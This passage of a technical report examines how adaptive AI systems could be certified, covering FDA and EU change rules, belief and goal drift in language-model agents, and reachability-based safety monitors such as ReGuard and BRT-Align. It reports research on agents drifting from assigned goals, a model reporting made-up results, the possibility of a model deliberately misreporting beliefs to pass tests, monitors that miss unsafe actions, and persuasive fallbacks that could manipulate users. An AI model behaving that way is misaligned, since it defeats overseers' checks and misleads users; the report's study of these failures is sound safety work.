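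The proof requires a finite list of states, correct labels, and a policy that always takes its highest-ranked action. The largest grid in the tests had 64 squares. The racing car in the section on reachability needed about 159 million grid points for five dimensions, so listing every critical state would be much harder for the car.

Labels that look only one step ahead are also too weak for a car. In the earlier lorry example, a crash is already unavoidable but still more than a second away, so no action would be labelled unsafe. The proof rules out this case by assuming that every critical state has at least one safe action. Engineers could instead label an action unsafe if it might take the car out of its computed safe set. Anisimov and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, using labels from a safety filter.

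Finally, SafeAdapt restricts changes to the policy and assumes that the old task stays the same. If engineers retrain the network that predicts people, the same movement can lead the car to a different belief. An action that was safe in a given information state may no longer be safe, so the engineers must recompute the labels.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek approval for a range of changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and once the FDA authorises both, changes that follow the plan need no further application.

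The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of scanner;
- a protocol for data, retraining, testing and release, with pass marks set beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol deals with them.

The plan should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A device that departs from its plan will generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

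In the guidance, the FDA also says it will consider plans for devices that update themselves. It notes that these plans are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates. A certified box of weights would be one such boundary, and software could enforce it at every step. But the box would protect only the behaviour that the engineers had listed, so the manufacturer would still have to show that the updated device diagnosed patients correctly.

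If a plan allowed each version to be half a percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by five points. Pass marks should therefore refer to a fixed standard. The law has a similar rule for manufacturers who seek clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one. They must use the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated version.

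The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Like other FDA guidance, its recommendations don't bind manufacturers. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new application.

A device with an approved plan doesn't necessarily learn by itself. Healthcare Dive reported that by November 2024 the FDA had authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market but had not authorised any adaptive AI device.

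Regulation of generative AI is less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October (FDA, 2026). The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), the risks raised in the discussion paper include continuous adjustment after deployment. Other countries may also adopt change plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for such plans.

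### The EU AI Act and aviation

The EU AI Act combines approval in advance with certification of new versions. Article 43(4) (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, even if the same organisation keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

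The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains this rule and adds that someone must also have assessed the changes at that point. Otherwise, a provider could describe a very wide range of changes without showing that all of them are safe. Under the recital, a system can count as new after a change that may affect its compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture, or after a change of intended purpose.

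It can be hard to tell whether a particular retraining run is substantial. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies that adopted the rules early complains that the definition is vague. Providers should work from the current text, since the Digital Omnibus on AI has amended the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes up to 30 July 2026.

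Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's second concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers models that developers train and freeze before deployment, and leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing and need a different kind of assurance. The ASTM standard for run-time assurance offers a partial way to certify a learning component, as long as the monitor and recovery function around it stay fixed.

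### Should a deployed system keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that freezing is often the wrong choice. They consider systems that use reinforcement learning, can't represent or find a perfect policy, and still receive a reliable reward signal after deployment. Four things keep changing for such a system:

- its own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation service changes what its users like;
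- the surroundings change for other reasons, such as seasons or wear;
- the people in charge change its goals;
- situations arise that never came up in training.

They conclude that a fixed policy will either become unsafe or need people to retrain it, which carries its own risks. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

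Two commercial systems show that continual learning can work at scale. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and collects data for each new update in 1.5 to 2 hours. Over time, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The ride-hailing company Lyft has a matching system that learns from the results of its own decisions, which brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested the system by switching back and forth between policies before releasing it worldwide.

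These examples are weak evidence about safety, because the gains are in accepted suggestions and revenue. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion, and a poor match delays a passenger by a few minutes. A car gets no such low-risk feedback. Serious crashes are so rare that the car would learn almost nothing from a reward signal based on them, while a signal based on speed or comfort could teach it to leave smaller safety margins.

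*Position*, a separate paper on AI governance (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), makes the case against continual learning. A model that was safe when its developer tested it could become unsafe, either because malicious users feed it harmful data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. Testing before deployment would then reveal less about the system people use. The SafeAdapt experiments support the concern about accidental unlearning, because unrestricted training on the new lake destroyed safe behaviour on the old one even though nobody was attacking the agent.

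Behdin and colleagues are right that a fixed policy can become unsafe, so its certificate should have an expiry date or depend on monitored conditions. That doesn't mean the system should change its own weights. A car with fixed weights can still estimate road friction and look up the matching safe set. When that isn't enough, engineers can retrain the network and test it before release. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a form of continual learning, but would prefer the system to decide when and how to update. Leaving that decision to humans helps a certifier because it allows time for testing between training and use. Behdin and colleagues themselves advise developers to keep testing after deployment and to have a fallback policy ready.

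### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, such as "the car recognises a fast person in time", and links each to its evidence and assumptions. If engineers don't update the case as the system changes, it soon becomes inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning the specifications that connect a system's parts and updating them to reflect changes in the model, its training data, the places where it operates and the evidence from use. They list certification over a system's whole lifetime as an open problem.

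The links show what an update invalidates. For the car in this report, they would look roughly like this:

| What changes | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to replace |
|---|---|---|
| The main policy | Safe sets, and the proof for an exact filter | Simulated failure counts |
| The network that predicts people | Braking distances and the fixed-worst-case safe set | The belief-conditioned safe set, the reliability check and simulated failure counts |
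| The brakes or tyres | Most evidence about how well the car recognises types | Every safe set, and simulated failure counts |
| The places where the car drives | Safe sets, if the list of types is still complete | The mix of starting states, and failure rates |

Evidence from use can fill some of these gaps before the new version takes control. Engineers can run a new prediction network on the fleet's cars while the old one still drives, and count how often people move outside the set that the new network would have guarded against. If this never happens in 459 encounters, they can be 99% confident that the rate is below 1%. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would collect that many in just over an hour. But a network with a true rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 10% of the time, so engineers should plan a longer test that allows a few violations.

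Such a test doesn't show how people would react to a car controlled by the new network, because the old network is still in control. The new version could therefore start at a low speed, such as the 5 metres per second at which the car in the worked example depended less on its beliefs. As results come in, the engineers add them to the assurance case and raise the speed limit. They should also state in the case beforehand which results would make them withdraw a claim, such as an alarm from the monitor described in the previous section.

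Frequent updates limit how much this evidence can prove. If the fleet's weights change every two hours, each version has only about 830 encounters. Even if there are no failures, engineers can claim with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 180 encounters. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need 4.6 million encounters without a failure, which would take about 15 months with the same version. Engineers could combine results from several versions only if they could show how much the versions differ in safety.

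## Measuring how a language-model agent's beliefs change

A language-model agent's behaviour can change as its context fills, even when its weights are fixed. To give such an agent a belief-conditioned guarantee, engineers would need something like the car's belief, a measurable quantity that changes by a known rule and accounts for how the agent acts.

Engineers can run a language-model agent's update rule directly, because the agent updates by processing more text. They can copy its context at any moment, add a possible next message and run the model. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine long coding sessions this way in *ContextEcho*. They copy a session partway through, ask the copy a question and then discard the copy, so the question never affects the original session. Identifying the beliefs that the rule changes is harder, because no part of the agent is labelled as its beliefs.

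### Where to look for a belief

An agent's answers are the easiest evidence of its beliefs to collect. Engineers can ask the agent for a probability, or give it a multiple-choice question and calculate how likely the model is to pick each option. But the agent's actions matter more for safety, so if it says that deleting a file is risky and then deletes it, a certifier should give more weight to the deletion than to the answer.

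A belief might also lie in the network's internal activity. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple formula trained to estimate one quantity from the network's internal numbers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences generated by a process with a hidden state, for which researchers can calculate the correct Bayesian belief. Probes trained on 1,000 positions in a sequence could decode that belief at 4,000 other positions, so the models track something like a belief, at least in this artificial setting. But training the probe required the correct answers, and nobody has those for questions such as whether the sender of an email is honest. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it acts.

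Asking a model to report on its own internal state doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined a test in which models predict which of two conflicting beliefs will dominate. Probes given only numerical codes for the names in the question did at least as well as the models. The models may therefore have worked out the answer from the names, without using information about their internal state.

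The agent's context and stored memory contain the text that produces all this behaviour. The full context and the weights together determine the probability of everything the model could write next. The full context is therefore a complete information state, but no computer can put every possible context on a grid.

A stated probability is small enough for a grid but leaves out too much, including the amount of evidence behind it. Suppose one agent has seen a tool work 7 times out of 10, and another has seen it work 700 times out of 1,000. Both might put its reliability at 70%. After three more failures, the success rate falls to 54% in the first agent's records but stays at about 70% in the second's.

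*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters could respond differently to new observations even when they had made the same prediction from equal amounts of evidence. The response depended on the form in which the earlier evidence had arrived, such as a list of outcomes, a summary or a stated rate. The safety calculation for the car requires the next belief to follow from the current belief and the new observation, and a language model's stated probability doesn't meet that condition.

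### How far answers and actions move

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured shifts by asking the model a question, giving it something to do, and asking the question again with the accumulated text in its context. For stated beliefs, the model chose between a supporting and an opposing statement, and the shift was the percentage of cases in which it changed sides. For behaviour, the model had a task and a set of tools, and another model judged which position its choice of tool implied.

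In the debates, two models from different families argued for ten rounds about 30 safety requests and 30 moral dilemmas, with three runs for each pair of models. In the reading test, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions.

| Model and activity | Changed its answer | Changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion with relevant facts | 72.7% | 43.3% |
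| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4, its own web research | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5, its own web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

For the debates, the researchers chose safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so the 54.7% doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 changes its position in ordinary use. A change of sides can also be small if the model started near the middle. The researchers therefore also used a scale from 0 to 100, on which GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points from its initial position during debates.

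The difference between the columns matters more to a certifier. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions far more often than its answers, while GPT-5 did the opposite in debates. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A monitor that checked only stated beliefs could report that the agent had stopped changing while its actions were still shifting.

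### Goals inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured behaviour directly. Their agents managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to invest in low-emission companies instead. The goals conflicted, so each investment served one or the other. The drift score is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget.

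A score of 0 means the whole budget goes toward the assigned goal, and 1 means none of it does. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after those 30 steps, with its messages and investments in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal over the next ten steps. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini first followed instructions to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and was then supposed to return to maximising profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the score back to zero within ten steps of taking over.

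Many of the other models identified the right goal in the harder test and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell their old holdings. If a fund holds 80 units of the wrong stocks and the agent puts 20 new units into the right ones, the score is 0.8 even though the latest purchase was correct. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. Asking the agent about its goal would not have revealed this drift.

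When someone upgrades an agent in the middle of a task, the new model may inherit the old model's mistakes along with its notes, even if the new model passed every test with an empty context.

### Persona drift in coding sessions

Ding and colleagues studied how agents present themselves. They collected 57 real sessions of coding and similar work and tested 23 models at up to 12 points in one session of 9,643 agent steps. A typical question was "What's your favorite programming language?" In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might answer Python.

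Another model scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). The researchers also asked the questions after meaningless text of the same length and structure, to separate the effect of the session from that of length. The real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. Among models tested at all 12 points, the change ranged from a drop of 0.83 to a rise of 0.15. In a later test in September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20, GPT-6's hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1's change was in between.

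The drift usually appeared early and did not build up steadily. Compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary, didn't remove the drift. Across 169 compactions, the average change was only 0.03 points. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects to the real session. The models were therefore responding to the kind of text in their context, not to anything they had learned from a particular project.

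The measured effect depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points, but when five judges from different model families were compared, the average fell for some and rose for others. Their scores were more consistent on which models drifted most. A certifier shouldn't set an absolute limit on such a score without naming the judge and having people check its ratings.

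A preference for Python is harmless, but the same change of manner could affect how an agent expresses confidence. An answer that moves from "I can't be sure" to "almost certainly" may reflect a new style rather than new evidence. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. But a reminder that didn't mention the assistant's persona worked just as well on tests of whether the models kept to a required output format.

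### Stored memory

Persistent memory adds a different kind of error, in which the agent has the right information but uses the wrong version of it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 questions about past conversations and supplied all the necessary evidence. The model got 36 wrong. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of those failures (about 5% of all questions) were state drift, meaning that the agent had lost track of which value was current. Drift was more common when an answer combined several sessions, where it explained 10 of 14 failures. Human annotators tended to attribute failures to drift less often than the judges did.

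Memory can also change each time the system rewrites it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies lossy compression, such as repeated summarising, as the main cause of drift in the meaning of stored knowledge. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the instruction "ask before deleting anything", the instruction has a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. The framework measures drift as the distance between numerical representations of the memory and of a correct record. This distance can reveal large changes, but losing the word "not" could reverse an instruction while barely changing the representation of a long memory. Engineers should keep safety instructions outside the text that the agent summarises.

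### The martingale test

A Bayesian system can't expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a file is safe to delete and is about to check a log:

- With probability 0.6, the log shows no recent use, and the agent's belief rises to 90%.
- With probability 0.4, the log shows recent use, and its belief falls to 40%.

The expected next belief is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, the same as the current belief. If the agent expected to end up at 80% on average, it should already be at 80%. This is the martingale property, which also kept the evidence in the monitoring test from growing on average when nothing had changed.

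*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applied this test to language models using simple random sequences such as coin flips. Most models passed on short sequences but failed on longer ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

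*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's beliefs change while it reasons. A judge rated the model's confidence at successive steps, and the researchers fitted a line relating each change in belief to the belief before it. For a Bayesian reasoner, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

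When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.103 on questions about opinions and values. At that slope, two beliefs that start at 20% and 80% move about 6 percentage points further apart with each step of reasoning. Entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts less accurate than always answering 50%.

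An agent can have a slope of zero and still fail the full test. If its belief rose by five points at every step, wherever it started, the slope would be zero but the drift would be entirely predictable. A certifier should therefore ask for the average change as well as the slope.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) needed no judge because it used multiple-choice questions, for which the model's probabilities can be computed exactly. The model answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the probabilities shouldn't change on average. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers from separate runs beforehand greatly reduced the drift, and so did extra training.

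Stable beliefs can still be wrong. On one set of science questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points when it answered directly. After the extra training, the gap was 19.4 points with one sample answer and 8.5 with five. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian updating but doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

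### Are current models Bayesian?

Language models can reach the correct beliefs if they have time to reason and are given the right model of the evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with eight invented classes of protein and six experiments that could help tell them apart. Each language model was told the starting probabilities and how the results of each experiment depended on the class, so the correct belief could be calculated.

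Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian system that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal system. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it matched the ideal system on the harder version too.

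This shows that language models can carry out Bayesian updates, which earlier results had put in doubt. But a deployed agent isn't given the probability of each observation. If a contractor asks for a password, for example, the agent has to estimate how often honest contractors do that. If the estimate is wrong, doing the calculation correctly won't fix it.

In other tests, the errors go in both directions:

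- *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models could react too strongly to a series of coin flips.
- In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), every model overreacted to new data, both in its reasoning and in the experiments it proposed.
- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B made updates of about the right size early in a repeated game, but later made updates that were too small.
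- In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. A Bayesian juror's verdict wouldn't depend on the order, and telling the models to use Bayes' rule didn't fix the problem.

In the worked example with the car, overreacting and underreacting to evidence are both dangerous because either can leave the probability of the fast type below the 20% threshold when it should be above it. If that probability starts at 50%, a slow reading should triple the odds on the slow type and lower it to 25%. A system whose updates were 1.5 times the right size, measured in log-odds, would lower it to 16% and ignore the fast type too soon. Now suppose the fast type is at 10% and a fast reading arrives. The probability should rise to 25%, but a system whose updates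 were half the right size would raise it only to 16%. If an agent overreacts early in a task and underreacts later, no single correction factor will fix both errors.

### Justified revision and drift

A large change of belief isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that reads a security warning should become more suspicious. But text should make an agent more confident in a claim only if that text was more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

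Repeating a report can show whether an agent changes its beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 50% and receives a report that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Its belief should rise to 75%. If two colleagues then forward the same report, its belief should stay at 75%, because the copies add no new evidence. An agent that treated the original and both copies as independent evidence would reach 96%.

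*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark built around this distinction, with 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. It tests how well a model tracks a user's beliefs, not its own. Its evidence sensitivity index is how often the model's estimate changes when there is new evidence minus how often it changes when there is none. A perfect tracker would score +1. When the models could retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63 and GPT-4o scored +0.42. Both models are old, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

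The benchmark's separate score for resisting drift compares the direction of change in the model's estimate with the direction of change in the user's true belief. If the user's belief hasn't changed, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does. The reported scores are therefore weak evidence of resistance to drift, and of the trade-off with adaptability that Myakala and colleagues infer from them.

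Engineers could apply the idea behind the evidence sensitivity index to an agent's own beliefs. They would continue copies of its context in four ways: with new evidence, with a repeat of old evidence, with a user who insists without giving reasons, and with irrelevant text of the same length. Only the new evidence should move the belief much. They could also instruct one persuader to argue for a claim and another to argue against it, whether or not the claim is true. If the agent ends up agreeing with whichever persuader it meets, it is responding to pressure.

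It is harder to tell whether a belief change is justified when the model has read natural text. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* tested whether facts in the text caused the shift by hiding the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the complete conservative texts, and in 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the overall framing mattered more than specific information. But those 200 sentences alone also produced a 90% shift, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of the facts. Some of the shifts after debates may also have been justified, since a good argument is a reason to reconsider a moral dilemma.

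### Could a certifier set a threshold?

A guarantee about an agent's belief could most practically define that belief as the probability the agent states when asked a narrow question with a checkable answer, such as "Is the sender of this message an impostor?" Engineers can ask the question in a copy of the agent's context so that it doesn't disturb the agent's work. But one answer isn't enough to establish a belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal that beliefs should also be accurate, coherent, uniform and used in decisions.

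Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models use the probabilities they state. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate chat, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captured everything relevant that the model knew, the decision would not help predict whether the patient had the disease once that probability was known. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task.

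The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues caution that a sophisticated model could pass such tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

The coherence of a model's forecasts depends on how engineers ask the questions. Filbry and colleagues checked whether models' forecasts obeyed basic rules of probability, such as that a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When the models answered related questions in separate chats, they usually broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. A certificate should therefore specify the wording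 of the questions and require the agent to answer related ones in a single chat.

A threshold depends on low probabilities, which can be badly wrong even when a model is usually right. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 61% of questions correctly when asked directly. Its average penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, was 5.5, compared with 1.4 for guessing equally among four options. If nearly all of the penalty came from the questions it got wrong, the correct answers to those questions typically received a probability of about one in a million, and almost any threshold would have excluded them. Showing the model five sample answers reduced the penalty to 1.1, so how engineers obtain a probability can matter as much as the threshold they apply to it.

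A certifier should therefore treat the stated probability as a score and measure how often it falls below the threshold when the claim is true. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 messages from impostors, and the agent puts the probability of an impostor below 5% for 12 of them. The observed miss rate is 1.2%, and the binomial formula used to test the car gives an upper bound of about 2.3% with 99% confidence. The certificate should state the 2.3%, because the 5% threshold doesn't measure how often the agent misses an impostor. The test also has to include long sessions, inherited contexts and old memories if the agent will meet them in use. The bound won't cover impostors who adapt to the agent.

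A belief-conditioned guarantee must also cover the beliefs that the agent could reach later. Engineers can run the exact update on any text they choose, but there are too many possible texts to test them all. Even with only ten possible messages at each of eight steps, there are 100 million sequences, and real messages vary far more. Engineers can sample sequences at random, or train an adversary to search for harmful ones, and count the failures. Those counts can support a statistical claim about a narrow question, but not a worst-case proof like the one a grid gives for a car.

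## Certifying a language-model agent

Sampled tests leave out most of the conversations an agent could have. A worst-case analysis would cover all of them, and Bajcsy and Fisac have outlined one for an AI system that talks to people.

### A safety filter for conversations

In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child may pick a metal one and put it in the microwave several messages later. The first reply contains nothing harmful, so a check on its wording would let it through. A filter that accounted for later steps would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

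Bajcsy and Fisac model the conversation as a game with the same parts as the highway crossing. The AI's internal state *z* corresponds to the information state. For a chatbot, *z* could be the list of numbers that encodes the conversation so far. The update rule is then the network that recalculates this list after each message. The user corresponds to the person crossing the road. The set *Û*(*z*) contains everything the user might do next, given what the AI knows. Designers can include every possible action or leave out reckless ones, such as knowingly doing something dangerous. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model to simulate many different users when deciding what belongs in the set.

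The value function then satisfies

*V*(*z*) = maxₐ minᵤ min { *g*(*z*), averageₒ *V*(*F*(*z*, *a*, *u*, *o*)) },

where *a* is the AI's output, *u* is the user's action and *o* is anything else the AI observes. This looks like the belief-space Isaacs equation, but the car's margin was *g*(*x*), which depended on where the car and the person really were. Here the margin is *g*(*z*), the AI's own estimate of how close the user is to harm. The equation also averages over observations instead of taking the worst one.

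Their theorem covers a filter with the usual fallback policy, monitor and rule for intervening. If the monitor rates the starting state as safe, the AI never enters the failure set, whatever the main policy proposes and whatever the user does within *Û*(*z*). A poor fallback only makes the filter intervene more often, but the monitor has to predict correctly whether that fallback would succeed.

The failure set covers only harm that the AI recognises. Suppose the chatbot has concluded from an earlier message that the child's bowl is plastic, when it is metal. If the child then starts a fire, the chatbot's internal state still never enters the failure set, so the theorem's conclusion remains true. The same wrong belief may also have removed "the child microwaves metal" from *Û*(*z*). One error can therefore undermine both the definition of failure and the assumption about the user, whereas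 for the car a wrong belief could undermine only the second.

An AI can learn what counts as harm from rules written by its designers, from common sense, from a user's explicit feedback, or by inferring a person's needs from their behaviour. To illustrate common sense, Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn, and its reply included a warning that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. This single example doesn't show how often a model would miss a hazard. Bajcsy and Fisac expect such systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

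### Training the monitor and the fallback together

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built and tested ReGuard, a filter for language-model agents. The filter is a one-billion-parameter language model that reads a text description of the world and is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. During training, the margin comes from outcomes in the simulated world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a failure still counts as one when the model is wrong about the world.

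A single network supplies both the monitor and the fallback. It estimates *Q*(*z*, *a*), the lowest margin the agent will reach if it takes action *a* and then does its best to stay safe. The monitor checks whether *Q* is positive, and the fallback takes the action with the highest *Q*. The training equation is a discounted one like the car's:

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − γ) *g*(*s*′) + γ min { *g*(*s*′), maxₐ′ *Q*(*z*′, *a*′) }.

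Here *s*′ is the next state of the simulated world, *z*′ is the agent's next internal state and γ is 0.99. Each action's value is calculated as if this same fallback takes over afterwards, so the monitor learns to intervene while the fallback can still help.

A small shopping example shows why this matters. A cart holds seven items priced at $20, $20, $15, $10, $5, $5 and $5, a total of $80. The agent can remove two items before the order goes through, and the final total must be at most $50. With *r* removals left, the best it can do is remove the *r* most expensive items, so

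*V* = 50 − (cart total − the prices of the *r* most expensive items).

At the start, *V* is 50 − (80 − 40) = 10. If the agent first removes a $5 item, *V* becomes 50 − (75 − 20) = −5, and no second removal can bring the order within budget. A monitor that checks only whether the next action completes an order over budget does not flag the removal of the $5 item, because the order hasn't gone through yet. It flags the second removal, when every option fails.

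Pandya and colleagues found the same problem in simulated driving. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The combination did little better than the unprotected agent because LlamaGuard predicted failures too late for the recovery policy to help. LlamaGuard on its own had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action, whereas a real car would keep moving.

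In the main driving test, each policy used a written description to choose among three commands for steering a car past two obstacles.

| Policy in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with access to the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
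| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o are old models, so the gap between ReGuard and a current model may be smaller. For a certifier, the accuracy of ReGuard's monitor matters more. The monitor approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback would have recovered, but it recognised only 56% of those from which the fallback would have failed. The theorem requires the monitor to recognise these unsafe actions, so it doesn't cover ReGuard. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and suggest using conformal prediction to add a statistical one.

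In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. One failure in eight is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 47%, so this result can't support a certificate.

ReGuard also gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The prompt told ReGuard which steering action was safe, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard gave advice only if its monitor flagged the driver's plan, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. In one example with this driver, ReGuard stressed that the obstacle was dangerous and put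 its suggestion in capitals.

A fallback that relies on a person to act needs extra scrutiny, because training rewards whatever wording makes the person comply. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that systems that plan over long interactions could manipulate their users. The simulated driver also had a fixed character, whereas the user in Bajcsy and Fisac's game picks the most harmful response in *Û*(*z*). The results therefore don't establish that ReGuard could protect people who react differently.

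### Steering a single reply

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability within one reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its internal numbers change with each one. The paper's method, BRT-Align, uses the numbers at the network's 20th layer as the state. The margin comes from a classifier of offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. The value is the lowest margin the reply will reach if the model keeps writing. When the value is too low, BRT-Align tries small random changes to the internal numbers and applies the one that raises the value most.

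The more cautious of two versions warned an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text. With Llama 2, it flagged 98% of the replies that turned out to be offensive, but also 25% of the harmless ones. If 14% of replies are offensive, as with Llama 2 on one of the test sets, about six in ten warnings are false.

Steering made between 54% and 85% of the otherwise offensive replies inoffensive, depending on the model. Some of them stopped making sense, including one that contained the phrase "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

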